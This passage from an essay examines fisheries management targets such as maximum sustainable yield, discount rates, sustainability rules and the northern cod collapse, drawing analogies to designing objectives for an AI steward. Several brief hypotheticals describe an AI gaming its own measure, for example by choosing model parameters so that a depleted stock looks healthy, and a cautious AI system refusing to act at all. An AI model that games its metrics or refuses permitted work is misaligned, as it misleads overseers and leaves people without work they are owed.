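This history explains why MSY spread so quickly, but it does not show that the target is wrong. Schaefer's theory is no better or worse for its connection to the San Diego tuna fleet. The Rome report was also more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It calls for conservation measures when harm is merely likely, though Oreskes and Finley read it as permission to fish until a stock reaches its critical point.

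The history is more useful for showing how a technical target can obscure its purpose. Chapman's curve treats every fish that dies uneaten by people as waste, which implicitly makes people the only beneficiaries and leaves out the seal that eats the surplus herring. An AI system given MSY as its objective would adopt this judgement, although the formula rB(1 − B/K) has no term for people or seals.

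### Larkin's objections

By the 1970s many fisheries scientists had doubts about maximum sustainable yield as a target. *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, by the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin (1977), brought these doubts together and remains the best-known attack on the concept.

His most direct complaint was that fishing for the maximum puts the stock at risk. Heavy fishing leaves few old fish, so the population depends on fish born in a few recent years and suffers more when breeding fails. Pauly and Froese observe that even an agency that succeeds in aiming at MSY will have a 50% chance of finding the stock below the level that produces it. Depleted stocks may also recover more slowly than the simple model predicts. Pauly and Froese describe a version in which growth falls faster once a stock drops below a quarter of its unfished size. A herring stock of 100 tonnes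 would then add about 14 tonnes a year instead of 36. In the earlier table, a fishing rate of 0.36 held the stock at 100 tonnes, but with this correction the same rate would wipe out the herring.

Larkin also objected that one number can cover populations that differ from place to place. Suppose the 1,000 tonnes of herring are really two spawning groups that mix at sea, each with a carrying capacity of 500 tonnes. One has a growth rate of 0.65 and the other 0.15, so the average is still 0.4 and the agency still sets a fishing rate of 0.2. The fast-growing group settles at about 346 tonnes and yields 69 tonnes a year. The slow-growing group can grow by at most 15% a year, so fishing at 20% wipes it out. The agency keeps exactly to its target but loses one of the two groups and almost a third of the expected catch.

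Something similar happened to orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that gathers around underwater mountains. According to Pauly and Froese, managers calculated a single MSY from the combined biomass of separate mountains, although fish on one mountain do not replenish those on another. They also set the target too low, at 30–40% of carrying capacity, and many of the spawning groups collapsed. Pauly and Froese see the same mistake in the Antarctic krill fishery, which defends its catch as about 0.3% of all Antarctic krill, even though boats take it from local populations.

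An agency also can't take the maximum yield from every species at once, because species interact. If boats hold the herring at half their natural level, the cod that eat herring have less food and will not produce their own calculated maximum. If the cod recover, they eat more herring. Pauly and Froese, who defend MSY, accept this point and recommend keeping small fish that feed other animals above 60% of carrying capacity. An AI system could likewise be given targets that are each reasonable alone but impossible to meet together. It will then miss some of them, and unless someone has ranked the targets, details of the software will determine which ones it misses.

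The remaining objection is that MSY doesn't settle who gets the fish. In his verse epitaph for MSY, reproduced in Maija Holma's NorMER post *What are we aiming for in the Disneyland of fisheries management?*, Larkin wrote that it "didn't spell out how to slice the pie". Chapman had said openly that nations could not agree on shares and that competition would have to decide, with everyone stopping once the safe catch had been taken. His showcase was Pacific halibut. Before regulation, American and Canadian boats caught 35 million pounds in nine months of fishing. By 1948 they caught 55 million pounds in less than two. The fish had recovered, but the short season also suggests that fishermen were racing each other with far more boats than they needed. When an objective leaves out shares, the catch still gets divided somehow, and here the fastest boats got most of it.

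Economists add that MSY ignores the cost of fishing. Suppose that fishing the herring at a rate of 0.2 costs the value of 40 tonnes of herring, and that costs rise in proportion to the rate. The fleet catches 100 tonnes and keeps the value of 60 after costs. At a rate of 0.16, it catches 96 tonnes, spends the value of 32 and keeps 64, and the stock is 600 tonnes instead of 500. This is the largest profit at any rate, and the catch that produces it is called the maximum economic yield. Holma reports that Australia has used it as its main objective since 2007, and that reaching it meant cutting the number of boats by 11–45%, depending on the fishery. She suggests that job losses in the first years are one reason politicians elsewhere prefer MSY. The economic target protects the stock less if owners care little about future catches.

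### The case for keeping it as a limit

MSY remained a policy goal despite its critics. The European Union later committed to bringing fish stocks by 2015 to levels that can produce MSY, as Kell and Fromentin noted in *The Illusion of MSY* (2006). But scientists proposed using it differently. In 2001, the fisheries scientist Pamela Mace argued in *A new role for MSY in single-species and ecosystem approaches to fisheries stock assessment and management* that agencies should treat the MSY fishing rate as an upper limit and aim below it.

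The herring example supports her view, because the curve is almost flat near its peak. Fishing at 0.18 instead of 0.2 reduces the catch from 100 tonnes to 99 and leaves 50 more tonnes in the sea. Gulland and Boerema had similarly pointed out that raising the catch from 99% of the maximum to 100% takes a disproportionate amount of extra fishing. Treating 0.2 as a limit also leaves room for error. If the agency aims at 0.16 and the real fishing rate turns out 25% higher, the boats are fishing at 0.2 and the stock is still at 500 tonnes. If it aims at 0.2, the same error reduces the stock to 375 tonnes.

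Pauly and Froese go further and defend the original target against its later versions. They once thought it too simple, but changed their minds after fitting Schaefer's model to hundreds of stocks with newer statistical methods. They now consider the model more useful than many ecosystem models that need far more data. In their view, other scientists did most of the damage by changing the formula. Schaefer's version puts the peak at half of carrying capacity. In 1969 Jerome Pella and Patrick Tomlinson added a parameter that lets users move the peak. With one setting, it falls at about 12% of carrying capacity, so a herring stock of 120 tonnes would count as in perfect condition.

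Pauly and Froese say that agencies in several major countries came to use levels of 30–40%. They add that many assessments use records that leave out earlier, larger stocks, which makes the carrying capacity look smaller than it is. If the herring records began only after fishing had halved the stock, scientists might mistake 500 tonnes for the carrying capacity and set a target of 250.

Their claim that Schaefer's curve is the right one is harder to accept. Its symmetry, which puts the largest yield at half of carrying capacity, is also an assumption, and some species may well produce their largest yield below that level. But their warning holds even if Pella and Tomlinson were right about the biology. When the data are too poor to determine a parameter, whoever chooses it can make a depleted stock look healthy without reducing the catch. An AI system that estimated the growth model and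 was then scored against it could do the same. Someone other than the system should set the shape of the curve and the starting date of the record, and publish both.

Both sides can quote Sidney Holt, a founder of fisheries science. Current Affairs' *'Sustainable Fishing' is a Lie* cites his verdict that MSY "enthrones and institutionalizes greed". He also objected that no stock has a single MSY, because the largest possible catch depends on how big the fish are when nets first catch them. Yet in 2015 he and Froese wrote to the European Commission to propose fishing at about 60% of the MSY rate. Pauly and Froese argue that rebuilding stocks to around 60% of their unfished size would satisfy fishermen, consumers and conservationists. In the herring model, such a stock yields 96 tonnes a year. Fred, the activist who wants people to kill as few fish as possible, would still object, but the seals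 would have a fifth more herring than at MSY.

### How the world's stocks have fared

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the broadest count of fish stocks. Its latest report, from June 2026, covers 2,665 stocks and classes 62.4% as sustainably fished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The other 37.6% are overfished. The sustainable share was 64.5% in FAO's 2025 review, as World Fishing reported, and the drop continues a long decline. Sustainably fished stocks supplied a larger share of the catch, 72.6% of the landings that FAO assessed.

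The new count is more detailed partly because it corrects the error Larkin described. FAO used to assess about 500 stocks. Manuel Barange, who directs its fisheries division, told Mongabay that most of the increase comes from separating stocks that FAO had grouped together. European hake in the Mediterranean, for example, now count as twelve stocks instead of one.

Some regions do far better than the average. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood, warns that the global figure hides a wide gap between effectively managed fisheries, whose stocks tend to be healthy, and the rest (MSC, 2026). In the 2025 figures, the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada was above 90%, Australia and New Zealand were above 85%, and the Antarctic was at 100% (UN News, 2025). Barange attributes these results to effective management, and says that weak management does more harm than illegal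 fishing.

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), by Ray Hilborn and colleagues, supports him. It compares stocks that scientists regularly assess, which provide about half of the world's catch, with stocks in regions where management is less developed. Boats in those regions took fish at about three times the rate, and the stocks were about half as abundant.

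Both comparisons are observational, so some of the gap may reflect wealth. Countries that manage their fisheries closely tend to be richer, and within a country the valuable stocks get more attention. Barange says that tuna attract money for surveys because they are lucrative, whereas setting up management for low-value fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". Still, differences this large across so many stocks are hard to explain if management has no effect.

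They are weaker evidence for MSY itself. Agencies in the successful regions count fish often, limit catches and enforce the limits, and some, like Australia's, aim to keep more fish in the sea than MSY requires. The record supports giving a steward regular measurements and a cap it can't ignore, but it provides less evidence about exactly where to set the cap.

The score also depends on the target. FAO classes a stock as overfished when it falls below the level that can produce MSY, so the 62.4% measures how often fisheries meet a standard based on the largest catch. A herring stock at half its natural size meets that standard even if the seabirds that depend on it are starving, and regardless of how the fish die.

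## Weighing people who are not yet born

Maximum sustainable yield treats a tonne of herring landed in a hundred years as equal to a tonne landed today. Economists who assess public projects usually discount instead, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of d a year, something that happens t years from now keeps this fraction of its weight:

1 / (1 + d)^t.

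At a discount rate of 1% a year, a harm 100 years away keeps 37% of its weight, but at 5% it keeps only 0.8%. At the higher rate, an agency would accept losing 131 tonnes of fish a century from now to avoid losing one tonne today. Money and Banking's *How much is our distant future worth?* describes the choice of rate as critical for threats that are mostly more than a few hundred years away.

Developers make the same choice in reinforcement learning, usually without thinking of it as ethics. They multiply each future reward by a discount factor, commonly 0.99, once for every step of delay. That factor is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1% a year if the system sets a catch limit annually, but almost 13% a year if it makes a decision every month.

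### Reasons to discount

Economists often build the rate from a formula called the Ramsey rule:

d = δ + ηg.

The term g is the yearly growth in what each person consumes, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. δ lowers the weight given to future people's welfare itself. Suppose η is 1, so that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in a century will be about 4.4 times as rich, and an extra dollar will do them 23% as much good as it would do someone today. Adding a δ of 0.5% brings the discount rate to 2%.

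Growing wealth is the least controversial reason for discounting, because it treats a rich person in the future just like a rich person now. But it justifies discounting money, and the reasoning applies poorly to fish. If factories make more of everything while wild herring become scarcer, each herring may be worth more to people in 2126 than it is today. Higher human incomes also don't make suffocation on a deck less painful for the herring. *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* finds no purely economic guidelines for choosing a rate, and recommends using several rates, including zero and negative ones. The Ramsey rule gives a negative rate if people become poorer and δ is small.

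Part of δ can stand for the risk that nobody will be alive to benefit. If humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a benefit 100 years away would keep about 90% of its weight. People who think all generations count equally can accept this, since it only adjusts for probability. For an AI steward, the designer should include only risks that the steward cannot influence. If δ included the risk of a fish stock collapsing, reckless fishing would raise δ, and the higher δ would justify more reckless fishing.

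The rest of δ is pure impatience, or counting people less because they live later. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled*. The experts' most common answer for time preference was zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). They agreed more about the overall rate, and over three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Nesje and colleagues (2023) found strong support for 2% among philosophers too, in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, that survey had only 29 participants, who wanted economic calculations to give more emphasis to the conditions of future generations.

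The best argument for pure impatience is partiality. People may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. But this doesn't support a constant yearly discount rate. At 5% a year, an event 400 years away gets 1/131 of the weight of the same event 300 years away, though hardly anyone feels closer to one century than the other. It is also less clear that a steward appointed to look after future people may give them less weight out of partiality, even if parents may favour their own children.

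Some economists would avoid the ethical question by taking the discount rate from financial markets. In *The Spirit of Green*, Nordhaus describes the criticism that today's consumers and voters make the decisions while future generations have no say, though he does not fully endorse it. Most experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues wanted the rate to draw on both ethics and observed behaviour, with more weight on ethics.

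### An owner who plans for ever can choose extinction

Colin Clark, of the University of British Columbia, turned the earlier comparison between a slow-growing stock and a bank account into a general result in 1973. In the simplest case, the price of fish never changes and catching them costs nothing. In the logistic model, one more tonne left in the sea adds r(1 − 2B/K) tonnes to the stock's yearly growth. One more tonne sold and banked earns d. The owner gains by fishing the stock down for as long as the bank pays more, and stops when the two returns are equal:

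r(1 − 2B/K) = d, so B = (K/2)(1 − d/r).

If d is zero, the best stock is K/2, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. Berck's *Optimal Management of Renewable Resources with Growing Demand and Stock Externalities* makes this connection and criticises both rules for leaving out fishing costs and growing demand.

The imaginary herring are fairly safe under Clark's formula because they breed quickly. With their growth rate of 0.4, discounting at 5% lowers the best stock only from 500 tonnes to 438. A slow-growing deep-sea fish with the same carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes but a growth rate of 0.05 would be in much more danger. Its best stock would be 200 tonnes at a discount rate of 3% and zero at 5%.

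The next table shows why. The stock starts at 500 tonnes. Under each plan, the owner sells any surplus immediately and then takes the yearly growth forever. The last three columns give each plan's total value in tonnes of fish landed today.

| Stock kept (tonnes) | Sold at once | Yearly catch | Value at 1% | Value at 3% | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 417 | 250 |
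| 200 | 300 | 8 | 1,100 | 567 | 460 |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

At a discount rate of 5%, killing every fish is worth twice as much to the owner as fishing at the maximum sustainable yield for ever. This is true even though the owner has no rivals, makes no mistakes about the biology and includes every future year in the calculation. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes Clark's warning that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". An AI system rewarded for the value of the catch could learn the same policy. A yearly discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a discount rate of 5.3%, which is above this stock's growth rate.

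Real fishing usually costs more per tonne as fish become scarce, because boats burn more fuel and spend more days at sea. Clark allowed for this in his fuller model, where extinction pays only if the owner can still profit from catching the last fish. Economists have since disagreed about how often that happens. Sinn (1982) took an earlier model in which an owner wipes out any species that grows slowly enough, changed one assumption, and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, examined two Pacific tunas and Australia's tiger prawns and orange roughy. In all four fisheries, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even for the very slow-growing orange roughy. Once the stocks had reached that size, boats needed 20–30% less effort to land the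 same or a slightly smaller catch. Hilborn added that maximising profit works only where individuals or groups hold shares of the catch and so don't race each other for fish.

Clark was not persuaded, and in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) he, Munro and Sumaila argued that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "regrettably, not baseless". Grafton and colleagues replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources: Comment* (2010) that nobody can presume extinction. They showed that the most profitable fish stock may be larger than the usual target even when the discount rate is far above the growth rate.

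Much of the disagreement depends on the exponents α and β in a model where the catch is proportional to E^α × B^β, with E as fishing effort and B as biomass. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, fishing becomes unprofitable before the fish die out, so driving the fish extinct is never profitable. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the best plan. Grafton and colleagues' own estimates for one of their fisheries gave a sum of exactly 1.

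Herring swim in dense schools that boats can find even when few fish remain, so the cost of catching a tonne rises little as the stock shrinks, and β is small. Rising costs therefore give herring little protection from overfishing. Better fish-finding technology, including AI, would weaken that protection for other species too.

A low discount rate does not always save a stock either. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) considers species that need a minimum population to survive. If the stock starts small enough, a sole owner does best to catch all of it, whatever the discount rate. A steward that inherits a badly depleted stock therefore needs an explicit instruction to rebuild it.

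### When nobody knows the right rate

Experts disagree about the discount rate, and nobody knows how productive the economy will be in a century. Using the average of the plausible rates gives too little weight to the distant future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that planners should instead average the weights those rates give to future benefits. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average weight on a benefit 100 years away is about 0.19, compared with about 0.05 at the average rate of 3%.

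| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 61% | 76% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.8% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.00004% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

After 100 years, almost all of the average weight comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%, because discounting at 5% leaves a weight close to zero. The equivalent rate therefore falls towards the lowest rate anyone considers possible. The last column shows the average rate over the whole period. The rate for comparing year 100 with year 101 is lower, at about 1.1%.

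Uncertainty about the discount rate can decide whether the deep-sea fish survive. At a rate of 3%, catching them all is worth 500 tonnes and fishing at the maximum sustainable yield is worth 417. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, which still averages 3%, fishing sustainably is worth either 1,250 or 250 tonnes. That averages 750, while catching them all is still worth 500. An owner who is unsure about the rate should therefore keep more fish than one who is certain that it is 3%.

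Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this argument. If we instead calculate what a dollar invested today will be worth in 100 years, we get $2.70 at 1% and about $131 at 5%. The average is $67, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 4.3%, so the same uncertainty appears to raise the rate over time instead of lowering it. Freeman (2010) resolved the puzzle in Weitzman's favour by proving that a test based on average future value can reject projects that would increase people's expected welfare. This happens because the test ignores the benefit of spreading consumption more evenly over time.

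### Unknown preferences and unknown people

A discount rate adjusts the weight of a future benefit, but someone still has to estimate how large the benefit is. In 1960, regulators set catch limits for Antarctic whales with oil and meat in mind. Many people now pay to watch living whales, and a survey of whalers at the time would not have predicted how much they pay. People in 2126 may eat only fish grown from cells, and they may care about wild herring a great deal or not at all.

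The steward's decisions also affect who will exist, which creates a deeper problem, raised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Closing a fishery moves families to other towns, where people meet different partners and have children at different times. After a few generations, the population consists largely of people who would never have been born if the fishery had stayed open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that chooses to deplete its resources rather than conserve them. Later generations are poorer because of that choice, but they would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the depletion has not made any of them worse off.

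Policies affect which people are born, so an objective that defines harm as making somebody worse off can miss damage to future people. A system trained to avoid such harm could empty the sea without violating its objective, as long as the effects came so late that the people affected would not otherwise have existed. *Energy policy and the further future* (Parfit, 1983) proposed comparing populations instead. On this view, a policy can be bad because its future people have worse lives than the other people who would have existed under a different policy. This works when the two populations are the same size. When they differ in size, a steward that added up welfare might prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with excellent lives. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and they have not agreed on a theory that avoids both problems.

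A catch limit for a single fishery is unlikely to change the size of the human population much, so the question of numbers hardly matters and Parfit's comparison is enough. But the same problem arises sooner with herring than with people, because changing the fishing rate alters which fish spawn and which eggs survive. Within about ten years, nearly all the herring are different individuals from those that would otherwise have existed. An objective that protects herring for their own sake therefore has to compare how well herring live under each policy, regardless of whether any particular fish gains.

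### Objectives that avoid guessing preferences

A designer could specify what the steward must leave to future people instead of trying to predict what they will want. The economist Robert Solow argued in *An almost practical step toward sustainability* (1992) that a society owes its successors the capacity to live as well as it does, but not any particular thing, with rare exceptions such as Yosemite. Economists call this weak sustainability. It requires that the total stock of capital not shrink, but allows machines, knowledge and savings to replace nature.

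Under this objective, a steward could catch all 500 tonnes of the deep-sea fish if it invested the proceeds. At 3%, the fund would earn the value of 15 tonnes a year for ever, while the fishery yields 12.5. But this comparison uses today's price, and the last 500 tonnes of a species may be worth far more to future people. The steward would have to guess what they would pay, and this objective was meant to avoid such guesses. A later government could also spend the fund, and the animals that ate the fish would get nothing from it.

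Strong sustainability requires the steward to preserve particular natural assets because other capital can't replace them. If the deep-sea stock is on the list, the steward keeps it at 500 tonnes whatever interest the bank pays. This protects the fish better, but somebody has to decide what the list includes. If it includes only the species, the steward could lose this stock as long as others survive. Keeping every stock at its present size may be impossible when one eats another or the sea warms. The rule also sets no limit on sacrifice, so it would require as much to prevent a small decline as to prevent extinction.

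A safe minimum standard is less demanding. The economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed keeping a renewable resource above the level where its loss becomes irreversible. Richard Bishop developed the idea for endangered species. In his version, society maintains the minimum unless the cost is unacceptably large. His *The Economics of Endangered Species* compares approaches to public decisions about these species.

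The standard might require the steward to keep at least 200 tonnes of the deep-sea fish but otherwise let it fish for profit. Even at a discount rate of 5%, this would cost the owner only 40 tonnes' worth of fish, or 8% of the value of wiping out the stock. Keeping 500 tonnes would cost half of that value. The standard fails if nobody knows the level below which the stock cannot recover, and a stock that barely meets it may be too small to feed many predators. Someone must also decide when the cost is "unacceptably large". The people who pay for protection can object, but those who would lose the species are not yet born, so someone else would have to speak for them.

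*Aspects of Species Extinction* gives a more precise justification for keeping options open, using a two-period model in which a choice is irreversible and new information arrives later. Suppose that in ten years people will learn whether the living deep-sea stock is worth 800 tonnes of landed fish or nothing, with even odds. Until then, boats can take 12.5 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 3%, promising now to keep the stock for ever is worth about 404 tonnes today, less than the 500 from catching everything now. Waiting to decide is worth about 590, because people can keep the stock if it turns out to be valuable and catch the 500 tonnes if it doesn't. The robot in the off-switch game likewise gained from waiting, because it could then act on what the person knew.

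A steward with this objective would leave the stock alive and put off the decision. At a 5% discount rate, however, waiting is worth only about 496 tonnes, slightly less than catching everything, so the objective still depends on the discount rate. It also depends on guesses about what people might learn. Almost every action closes some option, and even waiting does if it leaves a town without income until its fishermen move away. Without a list of the options that matter, a cautious system could refuse to do anything.

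Of these objectives, the safe minimum standard is the easiest to turn into an instruction, and the other ideas can help to set it. The chance that future people will value the fish more is a reason to put the minimum well above the point of no return, and a low discount rate can guide the choice between stock sizes above it. If the minimum rises from 200 to 300 tonnes, an owner who discounts at 3% loses about 17 tonnes' worth of fish, or 3% of the total. The extra margin would protect the stock from a modest survey error. But if surveys report twice as many fish as there are, a steward that keeps the reported stock at 300 tonnes is really keeping 150 tonnes in the sea.

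## Checking the measure against the world: northern cod

Every target discussed so far requires an estimate of how many fish are in the sea. The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador show two ways this can go wrong. In the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated the stock, and it collapsed. In 2023 the federal fisheries department lowered the threshold for calling the stock critically depleted. By 2026 the stock's official status had gone from critical to healthy, although its estimated weight was only about a third higher than in 2021.

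### A target reached on paper

Northern cod once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked in 1968 at about 800,000 tonnes, most of it taken by foreign trawlers, and fell to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and cut the foreign fleets' share. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy) describes the cautious plan that followed. Managers would fish at a rate of 0.16, which was 80% of their usual reference rate, until the spawning biomass (the weight of mature fish) reached 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 they thought it had, and raised the rate to about 0.2. Later estimates put the average spawning biomass for the 1980s at only about 790,000 tonnes.

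The assessors had two main measures of abundance. One was the commercial catch rate, the amount of cod that boats caught per unit of fishing effort. The other came from research vessels, which towed a standard net at stations chosen without regard to where the fishing was good. The surveys always gave a lower estimate of the stock. The assessors had no justification for trusting one measure more than the other, so they usually settled on a figure midway between the two. That figure would still be biased if one of the measures was.

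The catch rate was biased. It more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues later concluded that part of the rise came from changes in the fleet's efficiency. If better gear and growing experience let boats catch 10% more each year from the same number of cod, the catch rate almost doubles in seven years.

The statistical method also left a lot to judgement. To fit their population model to the data, the assessors had to choose a fishing rate for the latest year. They looked for the best correlation, the smallest recent errors and a fitted line that passed close to the origin, but these criteria almost always favoured different rates. The assessors did not rely on the same criteria every year.

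The assessors made their largest mistake in 1987, partly because of a survey. The 1986 survey found far more cod than those of 1984 and 1985, which brought the two measures closer together. A stock can't grow that fast in a year, so the assessors considered whether the earlier results were too low. The water had been unusually cold in those two years, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish of species that boats rarely caught. Later analysis supported their doubts about the 1984 and 1985 results, but it also showed that the 1986 result, which they had accepted, was much too high.

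The 1986 biomass of cod aged four and over was initially estimated at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1990 scientists had lowered the figure to about 900,000 tonnes, only 60% of the earlier estimate. With an error of that size, a catch meant to remove a fifth of the stock removes a third.

The scientists recognised the problem in autumn 1988 and confirmed it early the next year. At the usual reference rate, the 1989 catch would now be 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous limit. The government allowed 235,000 tonnes, which on the new estimates would leave the stock about the same size after a year. This replaced a rule about how hard to fish with the weaker aim of not shrinking the stock, and left no margin for another error. The reported catch was about 250,000 tonnes.

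Poor inshore catches had been another warning. Jake Rice, a senior scientist who joined the fisheries department in 1982, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website based at the University of Washington, that inshore fishermen had some of their worst summers in a generation while offshore catches soared. By 1990 scientists were more certain of the decline but could not explain it, and considered foreign boats, seals and unreported catches in turn as possible causes. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

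### How catch rates stay high while a stock shrinks

Catch rates can mislead even if boats never improve. Suppose herring swim in ten shoals of 100 tonnes each, and a boat takes a day to find a shoal and catch 10 tonnes from it. Fishing then removes eight of the shoals, and the last two gather in a bay that every skipper knows. The boat still catches 10 tonnes a day, although 80% of the herring are gone. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability.

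A simple formula describes it:

catch rate = q × B^β.

Here B is the biomass and q measures how efficient the boats are. The exponent β helped determine whether an owner could profit from catching the last fish. The catch rate falls in proportion to the stock if β is 1, and more slowly than the stock if β is lower.

| β | Catch rate remaining after the stock falls by 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
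| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0 | 100% |

Fish with a low β are therefore at risk in two ways. They stay cheap to catch as they become scarce, and the catches give little sign of the scarcity.

Northern cod was a more extreme case, because the catch rate in one area rose as the stock fell. *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) describes the Bonavista corridor, a route that cod follow across the continental shelf. By the spring of 1990, about 450,000 tonnes of cod had packed into 7,000 square kilometres, at four times the density of the 1980s. The density stayed high through 1992 while abundance fell fivefold. As the area the cod occupied shrank, so did the fleet's fishing grounds. The catch rate therefore reflected the number of fish around each net rather than the number in the region.

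Skippers might have noticed little because fishermen look for dense patches of fish, and those were the last to disappear. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of survey tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. Tows of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then disappeared.

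Researchers disagree about how the cod came to be concentrated in the south. The density study found no shift in distribution as biomass changed. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) argue in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* that the cod moved south in the early 1990s, and that the pattern was not just the result of boats fishing out one local group after another. On either account, an assessor who relied on catches from the remaining patches would have overestimated the total.

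This could happen without anyone falsifying a logbook. Fishermen are paid to keep their catch rate high, so they buy better sonar and move to wherever the fish are. The cod fishermen were optimising the same number that the assessors used as a measure, so Goodhart's law applied.

### Did catch rates cause the collapse?

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, tested the popular explanation. He re-estimated the historical population from research surveys alone and compared the results with estimates that also used catch rates. The catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the relationship the assessors had assumed between catch rate and population size was a significant factor in the collapse.

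This conflicts with the hyperaggregation study, which attributes inflated quotas and excessive fishing to misread catch rates. Timing explains part of the difference. The extreme crowding began around 1990, after the assessors had already cut their estimates, whereas much of the 1987 error came from an anomalous 1986 survey. That survey could still have misled an agency that ignored catch rates.

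Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) report that careful analysts thought overfishing alone best explained the collapse, though cold water may have contributed by concentrating the cod. The fisheries department's current model, however, estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose so much in 1992–94 that fewer than one in ten older cod would have survived a year. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991, so many cod may have starved. But the model cannot rule out that some of these deaths were unreported catches.

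The collapse therefore supports different lessons for different years. Until 1988 managers pursued a cautious target with the wrong numbers, which is good evidence that relying on a poor measure is dangerous. In 1989 they had much better numbers, but the government still allowed almost twice the catch that the usual rule implied, and a better measure would not have prevented that decision.

### A new limit

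Canada sorts fish stocks into three zones. A stock below the limit reference point is in the critical zone, where it is suffering serious harm and boats should catch as little as possible. A stock above a second, higher line is in the healthy zone, and one between the two lines is in the cautious zone. From 2010, the limit for northern cod was its average spawning biomass in the 1980s, when the stock last produced a medium number of young. Managers had previously mistaken that level for a rebuilt stock.

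Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) records how scientists replaced this limit in October 2023. They moved the population model's start year from 1983 back to 1954 by adding old landings and tagging records, and included data on capelin and on very young cod near the coast. The longer record let them estimate how the number of young depends on the number of spawners, and from that the biomass at maximum sustainable yield. They set the new limit at 40% of that biomass.

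For 2021, the old model estimated 411,000 tonnes of spawning cod, or 0.52 times the limit. The new model estimated 368,000 tonnes, but this was 1.16 times the new limit. Dividing each biomass by its ratio gives an old limit of about 790,000 tonnes and a new one of about 317,000. The department wrote that the status had changed because the limit was lower, not because there were more cod.

The limit has continued to fall because each assessment recalculates it. The next table shows the limit for every assessment since, calculated in the same way, and also compares each biomass with the old limit.

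| Assessment | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Ratio to limit in use | Limit in use (tonnes) | Ratio to old limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 | 0.52 |
| 2021, new model | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 | 0.47 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | 0.69 |

From the first row to the last, the official ratio more than quadruples. The biomass rises by 32%, while the limit falls by 70%. In *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod*, the conservation group Oceana Canada also gives the old limit as about 790,000 tonnes and points out that the stock would still be critical under it. (The department's 2024 assessment describes the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one, but its own ratios make it about two and a half times as high.)

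The continuing fall is partly due to how the limit is calculated. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) warns that when the model estimates more natural deaths, it calculates a smaller biomass at maximum sustainable yield, which lowers the limit. The same weight of fish then gets a better status because conditions have worsened.

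The imaginary herring stock gives its maximum yield at 500 tonnes, so its limit would be 200 tonnes and its healthy line, at 80% of that maximum-yield size, would be 400. A stock of 210 tonnes is barely out of the critical zone. If the herring's food supply collapses and the carrying capacity halves, the limit drops to 100 tonnes and the healthy line to 200, so the same 210 tonnes now count as healthy.

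### The case for lowering it

Rice argues that the old limit had become impossible to reach. He told Sustainable Fisheries UW that by the 2010s scientists realised climate change and ocean conditions had made the stock much less productive, even without fishing. Managers agreed their rebuilding target was no longer attainable, but the department hesitated to change it. Rice is very confident that no management could make the stock much larger under present conditions.

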